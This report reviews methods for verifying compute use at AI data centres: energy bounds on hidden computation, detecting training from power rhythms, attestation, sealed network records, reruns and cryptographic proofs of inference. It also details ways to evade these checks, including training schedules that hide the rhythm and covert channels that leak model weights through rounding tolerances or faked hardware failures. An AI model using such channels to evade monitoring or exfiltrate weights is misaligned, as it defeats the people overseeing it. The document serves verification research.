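Kimpson and colleagues measured how much the energy per operation varies by running the same matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 with 60 combinations of number format, data and memory location. It ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers chosen to make as many bits flip as possible. The format alone changed the energy by a factor of 13.5, the data by a factor of 1.9, and the memory location by only 4%. They could not control the voltage on this machine, but estimate from other work that it could change the energy by a factor of about 1.5.

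### An energy limit and a capacity limit

Suppose a machine does C<sub>dec</sub> declared operations and C<sub>cov</sub> hidden ones. The meter records a total energy of

E = r<sub>dec</sub> × C<sub>dec</sub> + r<sub>cov</sub> × C<sub>cov</sub> + E<sub>0</sub>,

where r<sub>dec</sub> and r<sub>cov</sub> are the average energies per declared and per hidden operation. E<sub>0</sub> is the overhead, the energy that goes on everything except arithmetic, such as cooling and the current that leaks through an idle chip.

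Kimpson and colleagues assume that other checks have confirmed that the declared work ran, so the verifier knows C<sub>dec</sub>. It knows only that r<sub>dec</sub> lies between r<sub>lo</sub> and r<sub>hi</sub>, and that the overhead lies within a range of width ΔE<sub>0</sub>. An honest operator might have had both the data that took the most energy to process and the highest overhead, so the verifier can raise an alarm only if the total energy exceeds what that operator would have used.

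A dishonest operator benefits if the declared work and the overhead are in fact as cheap as possible, because the difference can then power hidden work without causing an alarm. That difference is (r<sub>hi</sub> − r<sub>lo</sub>) × C<sub>dec</sub> + ΔE<sub>0</sub>. Dividing it by the lowest possible energy per hidden operation gives the largest number of hidden operations. Dividing again by C<sub>max</sub>, the machine's capacity in the declared number format, gives

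energy limit = h × (r<sub>hi</sub> − r<sub>lo</sub>) / r<sub>cov</sub> + ΔE<sub>0</sub> / (r<sub>cov</sub> × C<sub>max</sub>),

where h is C<sub>dec</sub> / C<sub>max</sub>, the share of the capacity that the declared work uses, and r<sub>cov</sub> now stands for the lowest energy per hidden operation.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work occupies at least a fraction h of the period, so at most 1 − h is free. If the hidden work uses a number format in which the chip is γ times as fast, then

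capacity limit = γ × (1 − h).

The hidden-compute bound, β, is the smaller of the energy limit and the capacity limit. More declared work raises the energy limit by providing more cover, but lowers the capacity limit by leaving less free time. Since the operator chooses h, Kimpson and colleagues report β at the value of h that allows the most hidden work.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value on the A100 |
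|---|---|---|
| C<sub>max</sub> | Capacity in the declared format | 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second |
| h | Share of that capacity used by declared work | 0.42 in the worst case |
| r<sub>hi</sub>, r<sub>lo</sub> | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r<sub>cov</sub> | Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules (8-bit) |
| ΔE<sub>0</sub> | Width of the range for the overhead | 41.2 joules a second |
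| γ | Peak speed in the hidden format divided by peak speed in the declared format | 2 |

For example, in one second at h = 0.42, an A100 does about 131 trillion declared operations, which use between 144 and 287 joules. Adding this 143-joule range to the 41 joules of uncertainty about the overhead leaves 184 joules for hidden work. At 0.51 picojoules each, that is enough for 361 trillion 8-bit operations. The chip can also fit these into the remaining 0.58 seconds, because its peak 8-bit speed is 624 trillion operations a second. Dividing 361 trillion by the chip's 16-bit capacity of 312 trillion gives β = 1.16, which can exceed 1 because the hidden operations are 8-bit.

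A verifier who has only power readings and a confirmed number format therefore could not rule out hidden work larger than the chip's declared capacity.

### How close a real chip comes

The figure of 1.16 assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also used another A100 to compare honest ten-second runs with runs that did the same declared operations plus undeclared ones. Runs with hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity passed the meter test. In these runs h was about 0.22, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.72. The true worst case for this verifier therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

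The lower figure is evidence that arithmetic can be hidden, but it doesn't show that training can be. The extra work was 8-bit matrix multiplication, and the 0.51 picojoules in the formula come from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. The capacity limit also uses the chip's published peak speeds. With the speeds Kimpson and colleagues measured, 1.16 would fall to 0.91.

Other simplifications could make the bound too low. The clock speed barely varied during the measurements, but an operator could widen the range of r<sub>dec</sub> by changing it. The energy readings came from the chip's own counter, so they exclude the cooling and power conversion that an outside meter would include. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators, where engineers planned 2.7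 megawatts per main switchboard for computing and 0.3 for mechanical systems, mostly cooling. Actual cooling demand varied with the season and sometimes exceeded the plan. The racks' power supplies also consistently overstated their own consumption, so the engineers corrected the readings against sensors on the panels that feed several racks.

The gap between r<sub>lo</sub> and r<sub>hi</sub> also depends on the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues worked out β for 16-bit matrix multiplication, which needs little data from memory per operation. Chatbot decode and weather models need far more, and fetching data from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip. Where the data is stored could then change the energy per operation by much more than 4%, which would widen the gap. Nobody has published a value of β for chatbot decode or weather models.

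### Knowledge that narrows the range

A verifier can reduce β by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy per operation, instead of allowing for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. If that measurement matches the operator's chips to within 0.05 picojoules, as Kimpson and colleagues assume, β falls to 0.34. Such a close match is plausible for chips of the same model, since four A100s differed by only 2–3%. With a mismatch of 0.2 picojoules, which they use to represent chips from different manufacturers, β would be about 0.54.

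These figures also hold only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, which determines the voltage. Otherwise, the operator could run the declared work at another voltage, and β would remain at about 1. There is no practical way yet to check the clock speed from outside. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick it up, since circuits emit radio waves at their switching frequency.

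The verifier cannot learn how much energy hidden work uses by studying the declared work, so it has to make assumptions. Kimpson and colleagues measured part of a small language model running on real text and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times the energy used when multiplying zeros. If the verifier assumes that each hidden operation uses at least that much, β falls to 0.071. If it also assumes that a busy chip cannot have the overhead of a cold, idle one, β falls to 0.059.

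These results depend heavily on the assumption about hidden work, and that assumption is based on two configurations of one model. Kimpson and colleagues also considered the simpler assumption that hidden training must use 16-bit numbers. This reduces β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier can rerun the declared work. They argue that pre-training in 8-bit integers is not a realistic route to an advanced model. But newer chips also support 8-bit floating-point numbers, and DeepSeek used these for much of the training of its V3 model in 2024. The 16-bit assumption may therefore be less safe on current hardware than on an A100.

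At β = 0.059, uncertainty about the overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining gap. A trusted direct measurement of the overhead would reduce β to about 0.030. Every additional 10 watts of uncertainty per chip would add about 0.013 to β, so the fluctuating cooling load at a real site could undo much of the improvement.

### A hypothetical site with 100,000 chips

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, its capacity is

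100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The table applies the A100 results to this site. It is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the formula to many chips behind one meter, and newer chips would have different values.

| What the verifier has | β | Hidden operations it could not exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter and confirmed number format | 1.16 | 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
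| The same, but counting only what a real chip has been shown to hide | 0.41 or more | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> or more |
| Measured cost of the declared work and known clock speed | 0.34 | 2.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| The above and a minimum cost for hidden work | 0.071 | 6.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| The above and a narrower range for the overhead | 0.059 | 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The US reporting threshold, which the White House rescinded in January 2025, was 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At β = 0.41, the hidden work could be about three and a half times that threshold. At β = 0.059, it would be about half the threshold. The site would still reach the threshold after 196 days, and two such sites together would reach it in 98 days.

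These figures are upper limits on what the meter could miss under the stated assumptions, not estimates of how much useful training would occur. The 0.059 figure is for declared work that uses about 97% of the chips' peak capacity, which real programs rarely do. If the declared work used 40% of peak, the formula would give about 0.048, or 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Hidden training would also lose time to communication between chips and to interruptions by the declared work.

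### A rhythm about once a second

The bound uses only the total energy. The way power rises and falls over time adds little information about the amount of computing if the operator can freely vary the energy used per operation, but it may help identify the kind of computing. According to *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026), the shared pauses in a large training run can make power swing by hundreds of megawatts within seconds, enough to disturb the local electricity supply.

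*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models AI training as a cycle that repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. The chips compute for 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while they communicate. In the model, the length of the cycle and the level of power also vary randomly.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues use this model to simulate what a verifier's meter would record. They add a slow drift to the rhythm, because one overheated chip or congested network link can slow a whole run for seconds or hours.

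Ko and Zhu left out inference, which they expected to be intermittent and to run on separate, less power-hungry equipment, so Kimpson and colleagues had to design their own model of it. Their model is a constant load plus fluctuations for decode and brief, randomly timed spikes for prefill. They made the fluctuations large so that inference would be harder to tell from training, but gave them no regular rhythm.

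The simulated building runs one main job, which gets 90% of the peak power, alongside four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs. The main job is either training or inference, and the verifier has to determine which.

### Following the rhythm as it drifts

The drift spreads the signal's peak over many frequencies, which makes it harder to find with a simple detector that looks for a peak at one frequency. Kimpson and colleagues instead use a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that can follow a weak periodic signal as its frequency changes.

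The software takes five minutes of power readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates in 23 narrow frequency bands, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. It gives each band a contrast, the logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame. Then it searches for the path through the frames, one band per frame, that has the highest score:

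score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of bands by which the path moves) / 36.

Each move to a neighbouring band loses the path one point, so the path follows a drifting rhythm only if the rhythm is strong enough to make up for the lost points. Inference also has strong fluctuations, but they appear in different bands from one frame to the next, so a path that followed them would lose too many points. Kimpson and colleagues set the cut-off at about 0.91, a score that only 1% of simulated traces with inference as the main job exceeded. One example of pure inference scored 0.73.

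When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected at least 96% of training traces even with the largest drift, and all of them with moderate drift. A detector tuned to a fixed frequency detected 98% of training traces with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. These rates come from 200 simulated traces of each kind.

At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, one meter would produce about three false alarms a day. This is far easier to handle than the millions of daily flags a chip-by-chip classifier could produce at a large site. But an alarm from a building's meter does not show which chips caused it.

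The meter could be simple, but it would have to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. When each reading was averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%, because a second covers a full cycle of a typical rhythm and averaging largely cancels it out. Many existing instruments are too slow. Microsoft's cloud, for example, takes server readings every one to five seconds. Electrical equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the signal. When this equipment removed 90–100% of the fluctuation near the rhythm's frequency, the tracker still detected 45–63% of training traces.

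### Hiding the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise that alter a training run's timing, frequency, power pattern or share of the building's load. They tested each at several strengths, for 46 settings in all, and the tracker detected at least 95% of traces in 43 of them. Adding idle time hid at most 24% of traces and made training take more than twice as long.

Varying the amount of work from one training step to the next was much more effective. It hid 55% of five-minute traces at its strongest setting, and a modified form hid 73%. Neither form slowed the chips, but both made the model learn less from the same amount of computing. In tests on a small language model with 30 million weights, the original form needed 267% more computing to reach the same result as ordinary training. The modified form needed 93% more, or 81% more after Kimpson and colleagues tuned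 the training settings.

If the 93% penalty also applied to a frontier model, a run that normally takes 90 days on 60,000 H100s would take about 174 days. That is a large extrapolation, because frontier models have thousands of times as many weights and their developers would have strong reasons to look for a disguise that slows training less. Kimpson and colleagues searched only a limited range of schedules.

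A verifier could use more than a single five-minute trace. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 24-hour runs and combined evidence from successive windows, with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 0.1% of runs. The test flagged every run with the 55% disguise within six hours. With the 73% disguise, it flagged 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day.

Waiting longer would not find all of the remaining 13%. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so this test might never have flagged them.

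### Other loads with the same rhythm

The more serious problem for a verifier is that other work can produce the same rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with three classifiers that used more features than the tracker alone. One added up a set of scores, another weighted the features statistically, and the third was a random forest. All three separated the simulated training from the simulated inference perfectly. Then Kimpson and colleagues gave them five loads that were not training:

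- a program that goes through every stage of training but discards the updates;
- a program that calculates gradients without updating the weights;
- a non-AI calculation that repeats a cycle like that of training;
- a power controller that switches up and down at regular intervals;
- inference with requests that arrive in a regular rhythm.

Each classifier labelled at least 97% of the traces from every one of these loads as training. In most cases it was 100%.

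Kimpson and colleagues created these loads with the same simulator and gave them a rhythm like that of training, so real scientific programs would not necessarily trigger the alarm 97% of the time. The program that discards its updates uses the same simulated trace as ordinary training, so no classifier could have told the two apart. The test shows what happens when permitted work has such a rhythm, but it doesn't measure how often permitted work has one.

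The underlying argument also applies to real meters. If two jobs produce the same pattern of power, every detector that uses only that pattern will flag them equally often, however good its classifier is. A faster meter may reveal differences that a slow one blurs, such as the dip during the optimiser update, but it would not distinguish training from a program that performs the same update and then discards the result.

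Programs mistaken for training are likely to belong to honest operators, since an operator with something to hide has little reason to imitate it. Large simulations, like training, have regular steps and shared pauses. Whether a weather model or weapons code resembles training would depend on how long its steps last and how far the power falls during each pause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated neither kind of program.

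Commercial work can also have a rhythm, as when servers process requests in bulk overnight or do only prefill under a steady load. The hardware can produce one too. Whenever the load on a single A100 varied, its power-management system caused fluctuations 0.31 to 0.45 times a second, which overlaps with the range the tracker searches. This should matter less in a large building, because the controllers of separate chips do not act together and their fluctuations partly cancel out.

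A verifier could list the frequencies at which each site's power draw is known to fluctuate and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. Compiling the list would require access to the site, and the verifier could miss hidden training whose power draw fluctuates at those frequencies. At a research centre whose programs change every week, the list would also soon be out of date.

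### Training without a visible rhythm

A building may still be training a model even if its power readings show no regular cycle. Data centres have reason to smooth their power use because large swings can damage the grid. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply for each rack that would turn a sudden 80% drop in power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. The building's meter would then record almost no trace of a cycle that repeats once a second, even if the operator had installed the equipment only to satisfy the electricity company.

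Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate an energy store large enough to flatten the load. They suggest placing a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If each rack contains its own store, the meters would have to go inside the racks, and the verifier would lose much of the convenience of measuring at the edge of the building.

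The rhythm may also be below the tracker's frequency range. In the earlier example of 64 accelerators training a model with 70 billion weights, one step took about 8 seconds, or 0.125 cycles a second, while the tracker's range starts at 0.3. It might still detect faster fluctuations within each step, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test runs outside their range. A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames, although this would make a drifting rhythm harder to follow.

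Reinforcement learning could also be missed, because most five-minute traces could fall within its long generation phases and look like inference. Training is also harder to detect when the chips are not synchronized. In a simulated example, the three classifiers detected 59%, 47% and 100% of traces.

The size of the hidden job also matters. The classifiers still detected every training run when unrelated work supplied half of the load. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share to as little as 20%, and the tracker detected it every time. In that test, however, the rest of the power went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs with their own rhythms. Neither test shows whether the tracker would find a run on 500 accelerators in a building where another 9,500 serve a chatbot. It might, because power spikes on separate servers rarely coincide, as in Microsoft's inference clusters.

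### Simulated inference and real buildings

A detector that works in simulation may fail in a real data centre that behaves differently from the model. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published GPU measurements and reports of grid disturbances, but detailed records from the newest data centres were not public. The strength of the rhythm is especially uncertain. Ko and Zhu assume that power falls by about 30% when the chips communicate, while *EasyRider* reports a fall of 80% for an H100. A deeper fall would make training easier to detect, but software that keeps computing while it communicates would make the rhythm fainter.

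The inference model is the weaker of the two, and the false-alarm rate depends on it. Kimpson and colleagues say they have not checked it against measured power. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) finds that existing data-centre models do not capture how chips move between prefill, decode and idling, and that a building's total power depends on how much these changes coincide. Its own model builds a whole site's load from measured traces. If changes on real servers coincide more often or more regularly than they would with random arrivals, the true false-alarm rate could be much higher than 1%.

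*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* published real power measurements of training, fine-tuning and inference on H100s, recorded ten times a second, which is fast enough for the tracker. The training and fine-tuning jobs ran on up to 16 servers. The data could be used to test whether inference on real chips lacks a regular rhythm. But the measurements come from sensors inside the servers, so they leave out the equipment between the chips and a building's meter, and scaling them up to a whole site required a model.

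A single chip is a poor substitute for many GPUs training together. On one A100, the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to wait for. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record training on many GPUs with a meter outside the machines, but they do not yet have the hardware.

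## Demonstrations of attestation, re-execution and network recording

A verifier using sensors and power meters has to infer what job ran from the traces it leaves, and different jobs can leave the same traces. An operator could instead supply evidence of what ran. The chip could sign a statement about its software, the site could keep a sealed record of its network traffic for later checks, or the operator could attach a mathematical proof to each result.

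Much of this work began with cloud customers who want to know whether a provider has switched them to a cheaper model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, proving which model version is running is technically tractable with current methods. An inspector also has to know whether anything else was running, which is harder to establish.

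### A signed report from the chip

Attestation starts with a secret key that the manufacturer places in the chip. The chip signs messages with it, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signatures. The manufacturer also issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. Nvidia's H100 and its successors support attestation.

When the machine starts, a small built-in program measures the next piece of software by calculating its hash, then runs it. A hash is a short string of digits that changes if even one bit of the software changes. Each piece measures the next in the same way, and the chip stores the hashes where later software cannot erase them.

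The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing this number and the stored hashes. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. It also confirms that the report contains the number it just sent, so the operator cannot reuse an old report.

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a scheme from Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company, in which a server receives its decryption keys only if the hashes match. The aim in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* is to protect model weights and users' data. Someone who relies on attestation for this purpose trusts the chip's manufacturer and distrusts whoever runs the server.

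Two rival states may have no chip manufacturer that both trust. American inspectors might trust the keys in Nvidia chips in China, but Chinese inspectors in the United States would have to believe that Washington had not made Nvidia certify a false key. Huawei chips reverse the problem. The inspected state also has the hardware in its possession, and researchers with physical access have repeatedly broken the protections on which attestation depends.

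For these reasons, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, advises against relying on chips that both sides must trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can build a weakness into a chip by changing how the silicon is treated, without adding circuitry, and that even an electron microscope would hardly reveal it. The draft adds that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. That history seems a stronger objection than any single attack, since a manufacturer can fix a known weakness in its next product.

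### Approved software and silent chips

A valid attestation report covers one chip and the software it has loaded. Older chips cannot produce one, and an operator can leave attestation off. If 9,500 of a site's 10,000 accelerators return valid reports, the other 500 may be broken, switched off or training a model. The verifier therefore has to link every report to a chip it has counted and find out why any chip returned no valid report.

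Approved software can also do forbidden work. A general machine-learning library has the same hash whether the operator uses it for training or inference. To rule out training, the approved program would have to be much narrower, for example a server that loads only listed weights and contains no code for a backward pass. Even that program could generate rollouts for reinforcement learning on other chips, and its hash would be the same however the operator used them.

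Attestation extends easily to a weather model, since a chip can measure any program regardless of its size or number format. But the verifier can tell from a hash what the program does only if someone it trusts has read the code and confirmed that the measured program was built from it. A national weather service might allow such a review. Without one, a matching hash shows only that the same unknown program is running as before.

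### Sealing the network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a recorder that does not depend on the operator's accelerators. Every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world would pass through a Secure Gateway Device.

The device first removes ways for the operator to hide messages. Data travel in packets, and the sender can freely fill some of the fields in each packet's header. The device overwrites these fields and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message. Where a field needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

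The device then calculates a hash for each group of packets and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the operator keeps the traffic. An optical splitter, a simple glass part that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that no secrets have leaked. Once the verifier has the hashes, any later change to the stored traffic will produce a mismatch.

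To test the record, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the traffic they were computed from. The working draft proposes sending this traffic to a guarded set of computers inside the operator's facility, which rerun the job. Each side supplies a small, simple computer that it trusts and uses an ordinary accelerator for the heavy arithmetic. The trusted computer gives the accelerator the recorded input but withholds the recorded output, so a compromised accelerator cannot just return the expected answer. A verdict leaves the building only if both sides' computers agree on it.

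If the operator cannot supply traffic that matches the hash, it fails the check. A rerun with a different result is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied or a component may have malfunctioned. The draft does not specify how the parties would investigate, but it warns that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation.

So far the device is only a design. A software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. They point out that other engineers have built devices that clean traffic at full speed, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also assume that guards and sensors would stop the operator from sending data out by another route, such as radio signals.

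### Three hundred checks

Suppose a site with 10,000 accelerators keeps one record for each chip and hour, or 240,000 records a day. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, a single random check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − *f*. The probability that *n* independent checks find at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

As a rule of thumb, a verifier needs about 3/*f* checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, where *f* is the fraction of records that are false. If 1% of the records are false, that means 300 checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% are false, 3,200 checks would find at least one with a probability of 96%.

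The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of hidden computing hardly depends on the total number of records, so a site ten times as large needs no more checks. But 1% of a larger site is more hidden computing. To find a fixed amount, such as 100 accelerators' worth, the verifier must increase the number of checks in proportion to the size of the site.

At the site in the example, 300 checks would repeat only 0.125% of a day's work. A verifier that can wait longer for a result could run far fewer each day. Five checks a day add up to 450 over a 90-day training run, and if 1% of the declared work were false, they would have about a 99% chance of detecting it.

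This arithmetic is more dependable than the earlier calculations about repeated sensor readings, because the errors in those readings were unlikely to be independent. In a random check of sealed records, the verifier chooses which records to check after the operator has committed to them, so the draws are independent by design.

The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record. If reruns exposed only half of the false records, the verifier would need about twice as many checks. The records must also cover similar amounts of computing, or the verifier must favour the larger ones when choosing which to rerun. Otherwise, an operator could hide a week of training in one record among a million.

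A weather model is harder to spot-check than a chatbot. The few chips that hold one copy of a chatbot can answer a request without the rest of the site, but each chip in a simulation needs its neighbours' results at every step. Weather programs usually save their complete state at intervals in case of a crash, so the verifier could restart from one saved state and check whether the program reproduces the next one. If the forecast uses 20,000 chips and saves its state once an hour, 300 such checks would occupy a machine of the same size for 300 hours, or 12.5 days.

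Smaller reruns would be possible if the operator also recorded the data that neighbouring chips exchange. For the 200-by-200 block in the earlier example, these data would be only the outer 2% of its columns. But they stay inside the cluster, and the gateway device records only what crosses the boundary.

### When honest reruns disagree

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. An accelerator splits long sums among many circuits, and the order of addition can depend on the chip model, the software version and the number of requests in the batch.

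A tiny difference can change which token a language model scores highest, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. The verifier can avoid this by giving the model the recorded reply and checking whether each token was a plausible choice at that point. If the model draws tokens at random, the operator also has to record the random number generator's seed.

Re-execution checks can be very sensitive. Activation-DiFR compares compressed fingerprints of the model's intermediate results. According to MATS, a research training programme, it can recognise a model reduced to 4-bit numbers from only two output tokens, and it ranks the altered model as more suspicious than the unaltered one more than 99.9% of the time. This is good evidence that reruns can expose a substituted model, but they would not detect a hidden training job that leaves the replies unchanged.

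Any tolerance for rounding also leaves room for hidden messages in the replies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from earlier tests on a model with 30 billion weights that about 0.1 bits per token could escape a check. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every reply and the chips are always busy. At the same rate per chip, a site with 10,000 accelerators would need about six and a half days to leak the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model.

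Making reruns identical to the last bit would remove the need for a tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues say that many inference programs already do this when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software whose results do not depend on the batch, supposedly with little loss of speed. An operator would have to log its batches and software versions, and the verifier would need the same kind of chip or an exact software imitation of it.

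Weather models are especially sensitive to rounding because the atmosphere is chaotic. A difference in the last digit grows until two runs of the same forecast show storms in different places. The verifier could rerun short stretches, before the difference has grown, or require exact reproducibility. Weather centres often build their programs to give identical results on a rerun because this helps them find programming errors, so the requirement may burden them less than it would a chatbot company.

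Simulation output is also much larger than text. If a comparison had to ignore the last bit of every 32-bit number, one terabyte of forecast data could hide about 31 gigabytes of other data. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for language model services and give no estimate for scientific data.

### Rerunning a piece of training

If an agreement permits some training, the verifier would have to check that training too. As in Shavit's plan, the verifier could take a saved state of the model, repeat the next few training steps with the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved state.

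For the 70-billion-weight model, the saved state takes up 840 gigabytes and consists of the 32-bit weights and the optimiser's two running averages. Saving it every 100 steps, about every 13 minutes on 64 accelerators, would produce roughly 90 terabytes a day. One check would take about 14 chip-hours. A large company could probably manage both the storage and the checks.

Recording the training run is harder. In the working draft, boundaries for inference would enclose groups of a few hundred accelerators, with the heaviest traffic staying inside each group. A training run would need one boundary around all its chips, or recorders on the internal links that carry gradients and saved states. In the example, each copy of the model sends at least 140 gigabytes of gradients every 8-second step.

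Rounding differences matter more in training than in inference, because each training step starts from the results of the one before. For inference, the Verde system obtains identical results from several models of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of operations and using 32-bit numbers. Verification would be expensive for an operator that had to train in 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Using the same model of chip for the rerun would avoid much of this cost.

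Cryptographic proofs of training are less advanced than reruns. Earlier systems could handle at most low-rank adaptation, and they replaced a GPU's usual arithmetic with a form better suited to proofs. Proofs of inference have improved much faster.

### FlashProve

A cryptographic proof would let the operator leave its weights where they are, instead of bringing them into a room with the verifier's equipment as a rerun requires. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November. FlashProve produces a zkSNARK, a short proof that a calculation gave the stated result. The proof doesn't reveal the secret numbers used in the calculation.

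The company that runs the model first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. The commitment works much like a hash. For each reply, the company's software expresses the model's calculation as a large set of equations and produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy them. The verifier uses the proof to test random combinations of the equations, and a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Anthropic mainly discusses users who want to know which model answered them, but suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with AI pacing requirements.

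Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion work on any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these measurements:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving on one H100 | about 110 tokens a second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | about 19 megabytes |
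| Time to check that proof on 24 processor threads | about 17 seconds |
| Preparation for each model | about 39 minutes, valid for about 16 million requests |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | about 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, gives the range as roughly 70 to 95 times and explains that the comparison is with prefill, the efficient phase in which a model processes a prompt. This is still a large advance. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

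An inspector needs proofs for only a sample of replies. Proving 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 8.3 hours, which is a trivial amount of computing for a large site. Proving every reply, by contrast, would require at least 70 extra accelerators for each one that serves users.

The restrictions on the model are a greater obstacle. According to Infobae, FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than many real conversations need. The model must be a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of its weights for each token. It must also calculate in whole numbers and choose its tokens without randomness. Ticong reports that researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number version, and none matched that version's highest-scoring token at every position. An operator would therefore have to serve the whole-number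 version to its users or accept a looser check that proves less.

Help Net Security adds that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code all describe the same system. A treaty verifier would have to examine the code before relying on it.

Other systems relax some of these limits. According to noze, the company Attestable claims a window of 16,000 tokens, but its benchmarks are alpha results. Infobae notes that Attestable's code is not public. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) presents checks that run about 15 times as fast as a cryptographic proof on a model with 7 billion weights, but give weaker guarantees.

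None of this transfers directly to a weather model. FlashProve relies on the structure of one kind of language model, and a proof for a simulation would need its own equations, including equations for how 64-bit numbers are rounded. General-purpose proof systems can in principle handle any program, but they need much more computation. FlashProve also hides only the model's weights and leaves its architecture public, so a similar proof for a weapons code would hide the data but reveal the program.

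### Work that left no record

Suppose the operator of the 10,000-accelerator site declares 200,000 of the day's 240,000 chip-hours, and every rerun and proof is correct. The chips may have been idle for the other 40,000 chip-hours, or they may have been training a model. Sampling the records cannot show which, because they cover only the declared work.

The gateway device makes such work less useful. Cankaya and colleagues intend it to stop the operator from getting the results out, and say that it does not prevent the hidden work itself. It is most effective against large results. They estimate that faked hardware failures could carry about 1,000 bits a day out of a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. At that rate, sending out the 140-gigabyte model would take about three million years, but a short message would get through. A state could therefore keep a forbidden model inside the cluster, use it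 there and send out brief answers.

Memory accounting is meant to leave no room in a chip's memory for a hidden job. Monfared and colleagues ran a timed memory test on an H100 using random data, and memory accounting would extend that test to the memory's full contents. The verifier already knows what the memory should contain: the declared model's weights, caches it can recalculate from the recorded conversations, and random data that fill the rest.

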